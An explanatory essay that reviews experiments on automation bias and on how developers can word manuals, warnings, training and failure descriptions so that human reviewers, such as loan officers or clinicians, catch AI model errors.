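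The developer also has to check that the model's other inputs don't already contain the missing information. If an applicant's salary appears in the bank statements as a monthly deposit, a payslip with the same figure adds nothing. An officer who reads that the model "does not see payslips" might count the salary twice, which Holstein and colleagues call double counting. They didn't observe it in their experiment, but the type of heating shows how it could happen. Heating type predicted prices well on its own, but adding it to the model improved accuracy by less than one percentage point because the other inputs already carried most of the same information. The developer can run this check only with data on the missing input, and often the model lacks the input because nobody recorded it.

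### Explanations that a reviewer can check

Developers often try to make errors visible by showing the model's reasons. Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, an explanation helps only as far as it lets the person verify the answer. In one of their examples, an AI's answer is that a maze has a path from entrance to exit, and a person who doubts it has to solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. The person then has to solve only the mazes where the AI's path fails, so the two together can do better than either alone, even if the AI is worse at mazes than the person.

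The same type of explanation can pass this test in one task and fail it in another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source saying Einstein was born in Ulm settles where he was born, but highlighted praise in a film review doesn't settle whether the review is favourable, because the critic may go on to call the film terrible. Credit models often come with a list of the inputs that counted most towards the score. The list describes how the model reached its answer, but a loan officer can't use it to tell whether the applicant will repay.

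Fok and Weld compare 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation, and in all five the person and the AI together outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone. In the other 24, the explanation did not allow verification, and in 21 of these, including one on lending, the team did not outperform both. In the remaining three it did, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence.

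Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, when the results were already public, so hindsight may have influenced borderline cases and made the fit look neater than it is. Their standard is also demanding. An explanation that raised c from 30% to 40% without changing f would be useful to the bank, but would count as a failure if the officer and the model together still did worse than the model alone. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong reduced errors by showing which inputs the algorithm used, although this doesn't let anyone verify a particular forecast. So "only" is too strong if it covers everything a developer might tell a reviewer about a model. The claim is more convincing for reasons attached to a single output. It is consistent with the used-car experiment, in which fuller explanations raised agreement with no sign that people caught more errors.

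Fok and Weld concede that an explanation can also expose a gross mistake, as when a lung-cancer model highlights a mark outside the lung. They expect this to be rare, since a model can be wrong for plausible reasons. A model can also reach the right answer for a bad reason, and a reviewer who rejects the answer because of that reason creates an error.

Explanations are hard to use for checking lending recommendations because the model is making a forecast. A radiologist can check whether a scan shows a bleed, but nobody can verify in October that a florist will repay next year. A loan officer can verify only the facts behind the forecast. Suppose the model recommends refusal, and the stated reason is that sales fell by half over three months. The officer checks the florist's accounts and finds that sales fall this much every summer and then recover. That removes the stated reason for refusal,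 but the florist may still have too much debt, so the officer has to assess the rest of the file before approving the loan.

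## Telling reviewers how often the model is wrong

The easiest instruction to write is the model's error rate, such as "this model is wrong in 10% of cases". This takes no extra work, because the developer of the bank's model has already tested it and Article 13 of the AI Act will require the manual to state the expected accuracy. A developer without a reliable figure can write a general warning, such as "AI can make mistakes". Either statement can only make the loan officer more careful with every recommendation, which may or may not catch errors, because neither helps the officer decide which recommendations to doubt.

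### Experiments with an invented disease

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments on such messages. In the first, 175 university students played clinicians diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended only on which colour was more common. After practising with feedback, the students classified 60 pictures, each with an AI system's verdict, "positive" or "negative", above it.

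The AI was wrong on ten of the 60 pictures, always the ones with 40% dark and 60% light cells. Before starting, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. The true error rate was 16.7%, which Vicente and Matute rounded. The students then classified 25 more pictures without the AI, and finally estimated how often it had been wrong.

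| Message | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors where the AI was right | Errors on the misleading kind of picture, AI off | Estimate of the AI's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 13% | about 2% | 7% | 27% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | about 1% | 13% | 35% |
| None | 29% | about 1% | 19% | 22% |

Each picture had only two possible answers, so the catch rate c was 87%, 80% and 71% in the three groups. The false override rate f, in the third column, barely differed between them. The students who read the error rate therefore caught more wrong outputs and rejected hardly any more correct ones, which is what a developer would want.

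The statistics are less impressive, because the only two groups that differed significantly were those told "20% wrong" and those told nothing, and they did so only in the last five of the ten misleading pictures. The "80% correct" group did not differ significantly from either of the others. Some students had learned that mostly dark tissue meant disease and others that mostly light tissue did, and this supposedly irrelevant detail had a clearer effect on errors than the messages. Once Vicente and Matute adjusted for it, differences this large between the groups would arise by chance about 7% of the time, just above the usual limit of 5%.

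The uninformed students made more errors on the second five misleading pictures than on the first five, while the other two groups' error rates stayed fairly steady. So the messages may have kept people from becoming complacent. But the students classified only 60 pictures with the AI, which doesn't show whether the effect would last for a loan officer who is still reviewing files months after reading the manual.

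The students who had read nothing about accuracy gave the best estimate of the error rate, but they also followed the bad advice most often. Not knowing how often the AI failed therefore can't explain their mistakes. Like Skitka's participants with their gauges, they had the relevant knowledge but did not use it when deciding whether to follow the advice.

### A general warning, tested twice

In the second experiment, Vicente and Matute replaced the number with a general warning. They recruited 198 people online for the same task, this time with an AI that was always wrong on pictures with 60% dark cells. Everyone read that AI recommendations can help reduce human error. Half also read that AI systems "are not infallible" and can make biased or wrong recommendations.

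The warned group misclassified about 17% of the misleading pictures while the AI was on, and the other group about 30%. The difference between the groups was significant across the whole experiment. Both groups again misclassified only between 1% and 2% of the remaining pictures, so the warning did not make people reject good advice.

The third experiment repeated the second with 243 people and added a group who read the warning but worked without the AI. This time the warning made almost no difference for people using the AI. Those who read it misclassified 32% of the misleading pictures and those who didn't misclassified 35%, a gap that could easily be chance. People without the AI misclassified only 4%. Over all 60 pictures, both groups with the AI made just under four errors per person, while the group without it made about two.

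People were more accurate without this AI, so no warning was likely to make it worth using for accuracy alone. Vicente and Matute point out that organisations also adopt AI to handle more cases or employ fewer people.

They still see a benefit in the third experiment, after the AI was turned off. On the misleading kind of picture, the error rate was then 15% for the warned group, 24% for the unwarned group, and 6% for people who had never had the AI. Only the unwarned group did significantly worse than those who never had the AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly, so this is weak evidence that the warning protected anyone.

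The same warning therefore cut errors by over 40% in one experiment and hardly at all in the next. The pooled error rates, about 24% with the warning and 32% without it, are probably a better guide than either result alone. Vicente and Matute describe another experiment, by Vered and colleagues, in which participants learned about an AI's limitations and read that they could contradict its advice, but still followed its wrong recommendations.

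### What a reviewer can do with an error rate

In all three experiments, people could usually classify the picture on the screen correctly by ignoring the AI and looking at the cells, so a warning only had to make them look. Looking harder can also reveal a misread income figure, but not a payslip that is missing from the file.

Suppose the officer knows only that the model is wrong in 10% of cases. Every recommendation then has the same 10% chance of being wrong, so the best policy is to accept them all.

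The model's error rate becomes useful once the officer has found relevant evidence in the file. Suppose the model recommends 1,000 approvals, of which 100 are wrong. An overdue tax bill appears in 60% of the files where approval is wrong and in 10% of those where it is right. That makes 60 wrong approvals with a tax bill and 90 right ones, so an approval with a tax bill has a 40% chance of being wrong. If wrongly approving a loan is as bad as wrongly refusing one, the officer should still approve the loan. If the model were wrong in 20% of cases, there would be 120 wrong approvals with a tax bill and 80 right ones, and the officer should refuse the loan.

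In general, let L be how many times more common a piece of evidence is among wrong recommendations than among right ones. With equal costs, the officer should override only if

L > (1 − e) / e

The tax bill has an L of 6, which is below the threshold of 9 when the model is wrong in 10% of cases but above the threshold of 4 when it is wrong in 20%. This is the earlier scoring rule applied to one piece of evidence instead of a whole reviewer.

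An accurate error rate therefore helps the officer judge how much evidence to demand before overriding. But the officer still needs that evidence and some idea of L, and an overall error rate provides neither. Error rates for particular kinds of case, such as seasonal businesses, come closer to providing them.

To pass the same nine-to-one test at an error rate of 10%, a general warning has to raise c by more than nine percentage points for every point it adds to f. The bank's warning to be sceptical failed that test. The warning in the second experiment would have passed easily, because the participants could see when the AI was right and had little reason to reject good advice. But Vicente and Matute also cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which an explicit warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

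### The wording of accuracy figures

"20% wrong" and "80% correct" mean the same thing, so an ideal reviewer would respond to both the same way. Vicente and Matute recommend stressing the errors. The order of the three groups in their first experiment fits that advice, but the difference in results between the two wordings could be due to chance.

Earlier results are mixed. According to Vicente and Matute, Lacson and colleagues found in 2005 that the wording affected how people used an automated aid when searching for one letter among others. In *The effect of message framing and timing*, Kim and Song (2020) found that people accepted an AI's suggestions more when they saw no performance figure than when they saw one. Vicente and Matute report that it made no difference whether Kim and Song gave the figure as a 20% error rate or as 80% accuracy.

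Accepting the model's output less often doesn't by itself show that people became better reviewers. Writing "wrong in 10% of cases" instead of "right in 90%" does no harm, but a developer shouldn't expect it to help much.

### Disclaimers on chatbot answers

Many chatbots display a permanent reminder that their answers may be wrong. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested such a reminder with 400 people and advice from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model. Each person answered two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question alone, then again after seeing the advice. About half of the logic advice was wrong. For one group, all the advice ended with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".

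Bo and colleagues looked at cases where the advice contradicted a person's first answer. On the logic questions, people who saw the disclaimer kept their own answer against wrong advice 56% of the time, compared with 44% for people who didn't see it. They switched to right advice 71% of the time, compared with 66%, though that difference could be due to chance. So in these disagreements, c rose and f did not get worse.

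However, final accuracy did not improve significantly. People got only 36% of the questions right on their own, so someone who resisted the model's wrong answer often kept a wrong answer of their own. A loan officer who can only approve or refuse doesn't have this problem, because rejecting the wrong option leaves the right one.

The disclaimer worked less well with the jars. It reduced how often people almost entirely adopted a bad estimate, from 32% to 21%. They also adopted good estimates less often, down from 47% to 39%, but only the first difference was significant.

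Even the result on the logic questions is fragile. The disclaimer raised the main measure, the rate of following right advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice, from 1.17 to 1.62. Bo and colleagues tested three interventions on this measure, once for the logic questions and at three thresholds for the jars. Only one of these 12 comparisons was significant, which could easily happen by chance.

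Participants also saw the disclaimer only four times, while a loan officer would see it on every file. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed disclaimer may lose its effect as people learn to ignore it.

### Warnings and error rates for people who read scans

*Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) tested warnings on people who searched mammograms (breast X-rays) using a program that drew red boxes around suspicious areas. The participants had no medical training, so they first learned to recognise a few examples. In the first of three experiments, half of the 40 participants read that the boxes greatly help people find cancers. The other half read that the boxes were likely to make them miss a cancer if used incorrectly. The two groups did not differ significantly in errors.

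For the second experiment, Kunar and Watson wrote stronger messages. They asked one group to use the boxes. They told the other group that the boxes were often incorrect, and added "Please IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them" (CAD stands for computer-aided detection). When a box was in the wrong place, the second group missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms. When the box was right, both groups missed about the same number of cancers.

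c seems to have improved without f getting worse. But every participant read one of the two messages, so the difference may come partly from the message encouraging the other group to use the boxes. People told to ignore the boxes also didn't fully do so, since wrong boxes still increased their errors. A developer couldn't realistically put an instruction to ignore the boxes in a manual, because a hospital wouldn't buy a program its radiologists were supposed to ignore.

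In the third experiment, only 10% of the images contained a cancer, compared with 50% before. The strong warning again reduced false alarms but no longer reduced missed cancers. This experiment is closer to real screening, where most women have no cancer.

The change also shows why one error rate may not suit every customer. The program drew boxes on images with a cancer equally often in both experiments, and the same was true of images without a cancer. But the proportion of boxes in the wrong place rose from 43% to 80% because far more of the images had no cancer. An error rate that the bank's developer measured on another lender's applicants could be misleading for the same reason.

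Wrong outputs also mislead radiologists, who are far more skilled than these volunteers. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2023), a small study of lung cancer detection on chest X-rays, found that radiologists missed 2.7% of cases without AI. When the AI wrongly reported no abnormality, they missed between 20.7% and 33.0%, depending on the experimental condition. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when the AI had missed the cancer, readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the cancers less often and for less time. Telling them the AI's overall error rate would not have shown them where to look.

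Separate error rates for each kind of output are more informative than one overall rate. A tool's false discovery rate is the share of the scans it flags that are normal. Its false omission rate is the share of unflagged scans that contain the abnormality. Suppose these rates are 50% and 1%, and the tool flags 40 of 1,000 scans. About 20 of the flags are then false, and about 10 of the other 960 scans contain an abnormality the tool missed. A radiologist told only the overall error rate, 3%, would not know that half the flags are wrong.

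But even with the separate rates, a radiologist can't tell which 10 of the 960 scans the model missed, and a figure as low as 1% might encourage them to search all 960 less carefully.

A study of legal liability gave these same two rates, 50% and 1%, to people acting as jurors instead of to radiologists. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that two groups, of 652 and 682 people, read about a radiologist whose patient sued over a missed brain bleed or a missed cancer. In the brain-bleed case, 56.3% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, and 72.9% did when the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had not. According to AuntMinnie, jurors who learned the tool's error rates blamed the radiologist less. A hospital may therefore have a legal reason to ask for these rates, whether or not they help its radiologists catch errors.

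## Telling reviewers to verify, and training them about over-reliance

A general warning leaves reviewers to work out what to do. A developer can instead write "verify every recommendation before you accept it". It can also supply training that explains automation bias or lets reviewers watch the system fail. Psychologists tested all of these approaches in flight and process-control simulators, mostly with students, years before the AI Act required developers to write instructions.

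### Following an aid known to be fallible

In the first of Skitka's studies for NASA, 80 students flew eight short simulated flights. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, and pressed buttons when the plane passed certain points on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong directive on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail in both ways and that the map and gauges were always right.

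They still followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, so their catch rate c for these directives was about 35%. Almost a quarter followed all six. On average, they underestimated the aid's accuracy, thinking it gave correct directives 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%.

The students with the aid also missed, on average, 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce, while those without it missed only 0.18. Elsewhere Skitka gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65%, which would mean 2.1 misses. The 2.44 figure is probably right, because it and the students' other scores add up to their reported total.

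That total was 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for students without the aid, so the aid was useful. But a student who always followed the aid would have scored 88. On average, the aided students responded correctly to 5.6 of the aid's 12 failures and got about 5 of the other 88 events wrong. Even though they had instruments that never failed, they outscored the aid by less than one event in 100.

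### "Can verify", "must verify" and a lesson about bias

Skitka's second study tested ways to improve this. It used the same simulator and 144 students, 48 of whom flew alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student flew the plane and the other helped watch the instruments while doing multiplication problems. Half the students saw the word "Verify" with every directive from the aid. Each student also received one of three kinds of training.

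| Training | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 | Catch rate for wrong directives |
|---|---|---|
| You can verify the aid's directives | 3.84 | 36% |
| You must verify the aid's directives | 3.31 | 45% |
| You must verify them, plus a lesson on automation bias | 2.59 | 57% |

The lesson explained that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, described omission and commission errors, and taught the students how to avoid them. Students who received it followed significantly fewer wrong directives than either of the other groups. The order to verify made no significant difference by itself, and neither did the "Verify" prompt or the second crew member. The students who had the lesson also received the order, so the gap between 45% and 57% must come from the explanation.

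Nothing in the study reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same split between the two kinds of error in the journal version of the study. One plausible reason is that a directive on the screen gives people something to verify, whereas a missing alert gives them no cue to start checking. A loan officer who has learned to check every warning from the credit model may not compare two income figures when no warning appears.

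The improvement in c is large, but Skitka measured only the errors of following and missing, so the lesson's effect on the false override rate f is unknown. Extra false overrides could outweigh the gain, as they did with the bank's general warning to be sceptical. If similar training raised the officer's c from 30% to 50% but also raised f from 5% to 7%, the bank would make 113 wrong decisions, barely fewer than the original 115.

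The simulator probably kept f low because students could check whether a directive was right by glancing at an accurate gauge. Only some lending errors are that easy to check. Skitka also tested the students right after the lesson, so the study doesn't show whether the effect would last until October.

### Preventing and reducing automation bias

A much-cited review seems to rule out this kind of training. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias affects both beginners and experts and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions".

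Skitka's results support the sentence if "prevented" means eliminated. Even after the lesson, students followed an average of 2.59 of six directives that their own gauges contradicted. But the lesson cut commission errors by about a third compared with the "can verify" training, so the sentence is wrong if it means that training has no effect. The omission errors in this study are consistent with training having no effect, though training in later work did reduce them.

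A developer needs to know about the reduction because an imperfect reviewer can still be useful. In the bank's case, with f at 5%, a lesson that raised c from 36% to 57% would take the officer past the 45% threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as varying with the task, the interface and accountability, which fits the evidence better than the 2010 review's description does.

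### Why an order to check can fail

Skitka tested whether people ignore the contradictory information or see it and dismiss it. She asked 70 students to imagine a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other engine failing. The students read 18 versions of the story that stated how reliable the computer and the gauges were, and decided which engine to shut down in each. On average, they showed no preference for the computer and followed whichever source was more reliable.

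Two similar studies, using stories about a car and a nuclear power plant, also found no general preference for the computer. One source recommended acting and the other recommended doing nothing, and people often leaned towards acting. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had followed wrong directives mainly because they hadn't looked at the gauges.

This was encouraging because it's easier to draw attention to a gauge than to change what people believe about computers. But the students in these studies had nothing else to do and read both sources side by side. And if the only problem had been that people didn't look, ordering them to look should have helped more than it did.

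Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, recorded what people looked at. Engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When something broke, an aid named the fault, and the students could verify the diagnosis before ordering a repair. They had to click on a reading to see it for ten seconds, so the log recorded which readings each student had opened.

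In the second of two experiments, 88 students met a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. As soon as they had accepted or rejected it, the simulation stopped and the researchers asked what they had checked and what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted the wrong diagnosis, in three different ways:

- **Incomplete checking.** Six had not opened all the readings they needed.
- **Looking without seeing.** Four had opened every necessary reading but could not correctly report what it showed. Three of them said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the diagnosis implied, when it was much too low.
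- **Discounting.** One had seen and remembered the contradictory readings but followed the aid anyway, and could give no clear reason.

Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked.

The first experiment supports the same conclusion. Of the 18 students who accepted a wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading that contradicted it. They spent no longer on those readings than on readings that confirmed a correct diagnosis. Students who caught the error slowed down sharply when a reading contradicted the diagnosis.

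Across both experiments, then, 16 of the 29 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had done everything an order to check could require. In a bank, the software might record that the officer opened the bank statement and stayed on the page for 20 seconds, but the officer could still have missed that the income was €2,400, not €240. The bank can use these records to identify officers who never open the documents, but not to tell whether the others read them attentively.

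An order to verify most directly addresses incomplete checking, but reviewers tend to check incompletely when checking is laborious. In the first experiment, students with the most automated aid verified simple faults almost completely, but with complex faults they skipped steps that required adjusting the system and watching what happened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar result from an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when correcting them took extra effort.

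Following an instruction to "always verify" also takes constant effort and rarely turns up an error. If a model is right 90% of the time, an officer who verifies every recommendation will confirm nine out of ten. Manzey and colleagues describe a loop in which good advice raises trust, people check a little less, nothing goes wrong, and they check less again.

One possible remedy is to ask the officer for the result of the check, such as the monthly income shown on the bank statement, which the software could compare with the figure the model used. Entering a figure would be harder to do inattentively than ticking a box marked "verified". Manzey and colleagues didn't test such a step, and it would help only with facts that someone can copy from a document.

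### Training in which the system fails

All the students in Manzey's second experiment met a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, and half had also met one at the start. Two of the 44 who had met the earlier one accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. The difference was statistically significant, although it rests on only 11 errors.

Students who had experienced an earlier failure also checked more. In the longer sessions, they opened 97% of the necessary readings before accepting a correct diagnosis, compared with 92% among those who hadn't. Their trust in the aid fell sharply at first and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they kept checking at the higher rate to the end. This is encouraging for developers because it suggests that people can regain confidence in a system without becoming careless.

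But the benefit doesn't extend to every kind of failure. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students on a version of the same simulator and analysed the results of 23. All learned that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. For about half, the aid worked perfectly throughout training. The others saw it miss two of ten faults, and the experimenter told them after each training unit how well they had detected the faults.

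In the test that followed, the aid overlooked two faults and then gave one wrong diagnosis.

| Failure of the aid in the test | Only told that it might fail | Had also seen it overlook faults |
|---|---|---|
| First overlooked fault | 80% missed it | 18% missed it |
| Second overlooked fault | 22% missed it | 18% missed it |
| Wrong diagnosis | About 74% followed it | About 74% followed it |

This training reduced omission errors, which nothing in Skitka's study had done, but it didn't help with wrong diagnoses, which the students hadn't seen in training. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which some people saw wrong diagnoses in training instead. These people checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard that the aid might fail, but they were no more watchful when the aid reported no fault.

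So people seem to learn that one function of a system is unreliable, rather than the system as a whole. For the credit model, training on wrong refusals might not make an officer more alert to wrong approvals, or to a missing warning about mismatched income figures. The developer should therefore include a real example of each important kind of failure that the officer could catch. It already has these examples if it collected wrong outputs from its tests, which a bank buying the model can't easily do itself.

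The second row of the table suggests that reviewers learn as much from one failure on the job as they did from the training. But a loan officer rarely finds out promptly that the model was wrong. Training can provide that feedback immediately and without harming an applicant.

Caution about f is warranted here too, because neither experiment was designed to measure how often people rejected correct diagnoses. An officer who has just watched the model make six bad mistakes might start to override it on instinct. Mixing the failures with correct outputs, in roughly their real proportions, would give a fairer impression of the model but make the training longer. Both experiments were also small, used students and lasted only hours, whereas a loan officer may use the same model for years.

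### Warning recruiters and making them responsible

A hiring task is closer to most reviewers' work than a space capsule task is. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), 93 people, 90% of them full-time students, acted as recruiters. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to choose the best five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it didn't recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

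All participants read how the dashboard worked. One group also read how the AI had produced its assessments, that similar systems make errors, and that it was essential to check all relevant information. Another group read that EU data protection law obliged them to verify the assessments, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

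The warning about errors led to more checking, though not on every measure. For the first job, the warned group opened 15.2 pages of detail on applicants' education, abilities and personality, while the group that read only the basic description opened 8.3. For the second job, the warned group spent significantly more time on transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot.

The additional checking didn't significantly improve choices for either job. For the first job, the warned group picked 4.39 of the five best applicants on average, and the basic group picked 4.10. For the second, the figures were 4.39 and 4.46. All groups scored above four out of five, which left little room for improvement, so a harder task might have shown a benefit.

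Another possible explanation is that the warning told people to check everything relevant without telling them where errors were likely to be. Some of their extra effort therefore went into reading the transcripts, which contained answers to a personality questionnaire and couldn't reveal the dashboard's errors. An instruction such as "Check that the applicant meets each essential requirement, and read the titles of their degrees yourself" would have been much more useful.

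The warned group also rated its own decisions higher, at 4.26 on a five-point scale compared with 3.72. This difference may partly reflect more checking rather than false confidence, because two of the four questions behind the score asked whether people had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the assessments unchecked. People who check more should score higher on those questions, whether or not they make better decisions.

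Participants given the responsibility text reported feeling more responsible than the others, but the text had no significant effect on checking, choices or self-ratings. An explicit duty to check also did not significantly improve the results of Skitka's "must verify" group.

Professional pilots responded similarly. Mosier, Skitka and Heers made some pilots in a flight simulator explicitly accountable for their performance, with no significant effect. They found afterwards that pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. That may only mean that careful pilots also feel accountable. Likewise, in Skitka's first study, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

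Some of the evidence is positive. Kupfer and colleagues cite an earlier flight-simulation experiment in which people who were responsible for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, verified more and made better decisions. They also cite research in which people performed better when they had to answer for how they reached a decision, but not when they had to answer for its outcome. On that view, a bank should ask an officer how they checked a refusal, and not just penalise them when a borrower defaults.

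But an officer's account of the check may be unreliable. When Mosier and colleagues asked pilots to explain their decisions, the pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. The three students who reported a normal nitrogen flow made the same kind of mistake within moments of looking. A written justification is more credible if it contains something the officer could have learned only from the file.

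The developer can't make a loan officer accountable, because the officer answers to the bank. It can only recommend in the manual that the bank hold the officer accountable. The sentence "you are responsible for the final decision" mainly helps to settle who takes the blame.

### Trained physicians and a chatbot with errors

A recent trial tested people with far more training than Skitka's students. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan who took part between June and August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o's suggestions. The researchers inserted serious errors into some of the suggestions given to half of the physicians, while the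 other half received suggestions without errors. According to the trial's public registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), the training covered the capabilities of language models, writing prompts and evaluating the output.

The physicians who received flawed suggestions did significantly worse. They scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, and three of the six cases contained errors, according to the healthcare newsletter AI-Rx. If the score weights all six cases equally and the errors did no harm in the other three, the loss in the flawed cases averaged about 23 percentage points.

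AI-Rx concludes that automation bias "isn't an education problem", but the trial can't establish that, because all the physicians had taken the course. Without an untrained group, nobody knows how many errors the course prevented, if any. The trial does show that physicians with 20 hours of general training and complete freedom to ignore the chatbot were still vulnerable to its mistakes. A developer needs a comparison of trained and untrained reviewers who see the same wrong outputs, and that is still missing for these tools. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise for second-year medical students that began with a lecture on AI's limitations, and notes that little research has evaluated automation bias at that stage of training.

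In another trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. While assessing the cases, half of the physicians also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light derived from three other language models. They scored significantly higher than the other half. Both groups had the same kind of training, so the improvement came from the added information, but the trial doesn't show how much the benchmark figure and the case ratings each contributed.

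## Describing the kinds of case in which the model fails

The recruiters who were told to check all relevant information spent some of their effort on transcripts that couldn't reveal an error. A developer can spare reviewers this effort by naming the kinds of case in which the model tends to fail. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) call such a statement a behaviour description. It describes how a system performs on a particular kind of case, for example "this model wrongly refuses many seasonal businesses". A notice that a model uses gender or nationality is different, because it describes the model's inputs.

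Suppose the bank's model makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. It refuses 100 seasonal businesses, and 40 of those refusals are among the errors. An officer who knows only the overall error rate of 10% should override only on evidence that is more than nine times as common among wrong recommendations as among right ones. For seasonal refusals, that threshold falls to 60/40, or 1.5. For all other files, it rises to 840/60, or 14. Describing where the model fails therefore gives the officer a reason to override seasonal refusals more often and other recommendations less often.

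### Finding the weak groups

The simplest way to find groups of cases that the model handles badly is to sort test cases by recorded features, such as a firm's sector or age, and compare error rates. As *BehaviorBox* (2025) explains, this works only if somebody recorded the right feature. If the developer's data doesn't mark which businesses are seasonal, this method won't reveal a high error rate on them. Newer tools convert each case into a list of numbers, so that similar cases have similar numbers, and then search for clusters with many errors. A person or a language model still has to work out what the cases in a cluster have in common.

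People often misdescribe the kinds of case in which a model fails. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 people several groups of photographs in which a model often failed to detect an object. Two algorithms had assembled some of the groups, and the others were random samples of the model's mistakes. The participants described the kinds of photograph on which they thought the model did poorly, and the researchers checked each of the 180 guesses by testing the model on new photographs that matched it. People guessed correctly more often with the algorithms' groups than with the random ones. But different people often described the same group differently, and a guess that fitted more of the photographs in a group wasn't significantly more likely to be right.

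The same could happen in lending. Ten wrong refusals of florists could suggest a pattern even if the model judged 200 other florists correctly, so the developer has to measure the error rate on all florists, preferably in new data. Some groups on which the model does poorly also have no obvious description. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a paper on medical images, warns that clinicians may not understand groups that are discovered automatically. Similarly, a loan officer wouldn't know how to use a warning about "cluster 14".

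Chance produces patterns too. A developer who compares error rates on 100 irrelevant features can expect about five to look significant at the usual 5% level. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose a procedure for filtering these out:

1. Fix a list of yes/no features before looking at the errors, and split the test cases into two sets.
2. In one set, compare the error rates of cases with and without each feature.
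3. Shuffle the yes/no labels many times to see how large a difference chance can produce, and keep only the features that stand out.
4. In the other set, confirm that the difference has the same direction and is at least ten percentage points.

The procedure was tested on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, with 160 questions about linked tables. The model failed on 65% of questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of those that needed a short one, and the procedure confirmed this pattern. A standard statistical correction for testing many features, followed by the same final check, confirmed the same patterns and gave fewer false alarms in simulations. A developer can therefore use ordinary statistics, as long as they set aside some data for the final check.

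Strict checks also reject real weaknesses. In simulations with 150 to 160 test cases, the procedure confirmed a true difference of 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be about 36 points before the procedure confirmed it 80% of the time. The difference for seasonal refusals is 33 points, so a test this small could miss it too. A credit developer may have thousands of past loans but only a few from any rare kind of applicant.

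### Writing the description

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, use two measures to decide whether to teach people about a group of cases in which the model is weak. Coverage is the share of the model's errors that fall in the group. The error ratio is the number of wrong outputs in the group divided by the number of right ones. Seasonal refusals have a coverage of 40% and an error ratio of about 0.67 (40/60). A group such as "complicated applications" might cover more errors but include so many correct recommendations that a warning would hardly help.

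Stringham and colleagues set their cut-off at an error ratio of 0.5, which means the model is wrong at least one time in three. They accept that a lower ratio may be enough in high-stakes work such as medical diagnosis. If all mistakes are equally bad, the officer's threshold for evidence is one divided by the error ratio, so a group at the cut-off has a threshold of 2.

Cabrera and colleagues propose three rules for wording the descriptions. A description should be actionable, so that the reviewer knows whether to override the model and what to do instead. It should be simple enough to remember. It should also cover a significant failure, meaning one that is common or has serious consequences, because people start to ignore messages that appear all the time.

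A good description for the credit model would be "Four in ten refusals of seasonal businesses are wrong, because the model uses only three months of bank statements. Check a full year of accounts, and approve if the year's income covers the repayments."

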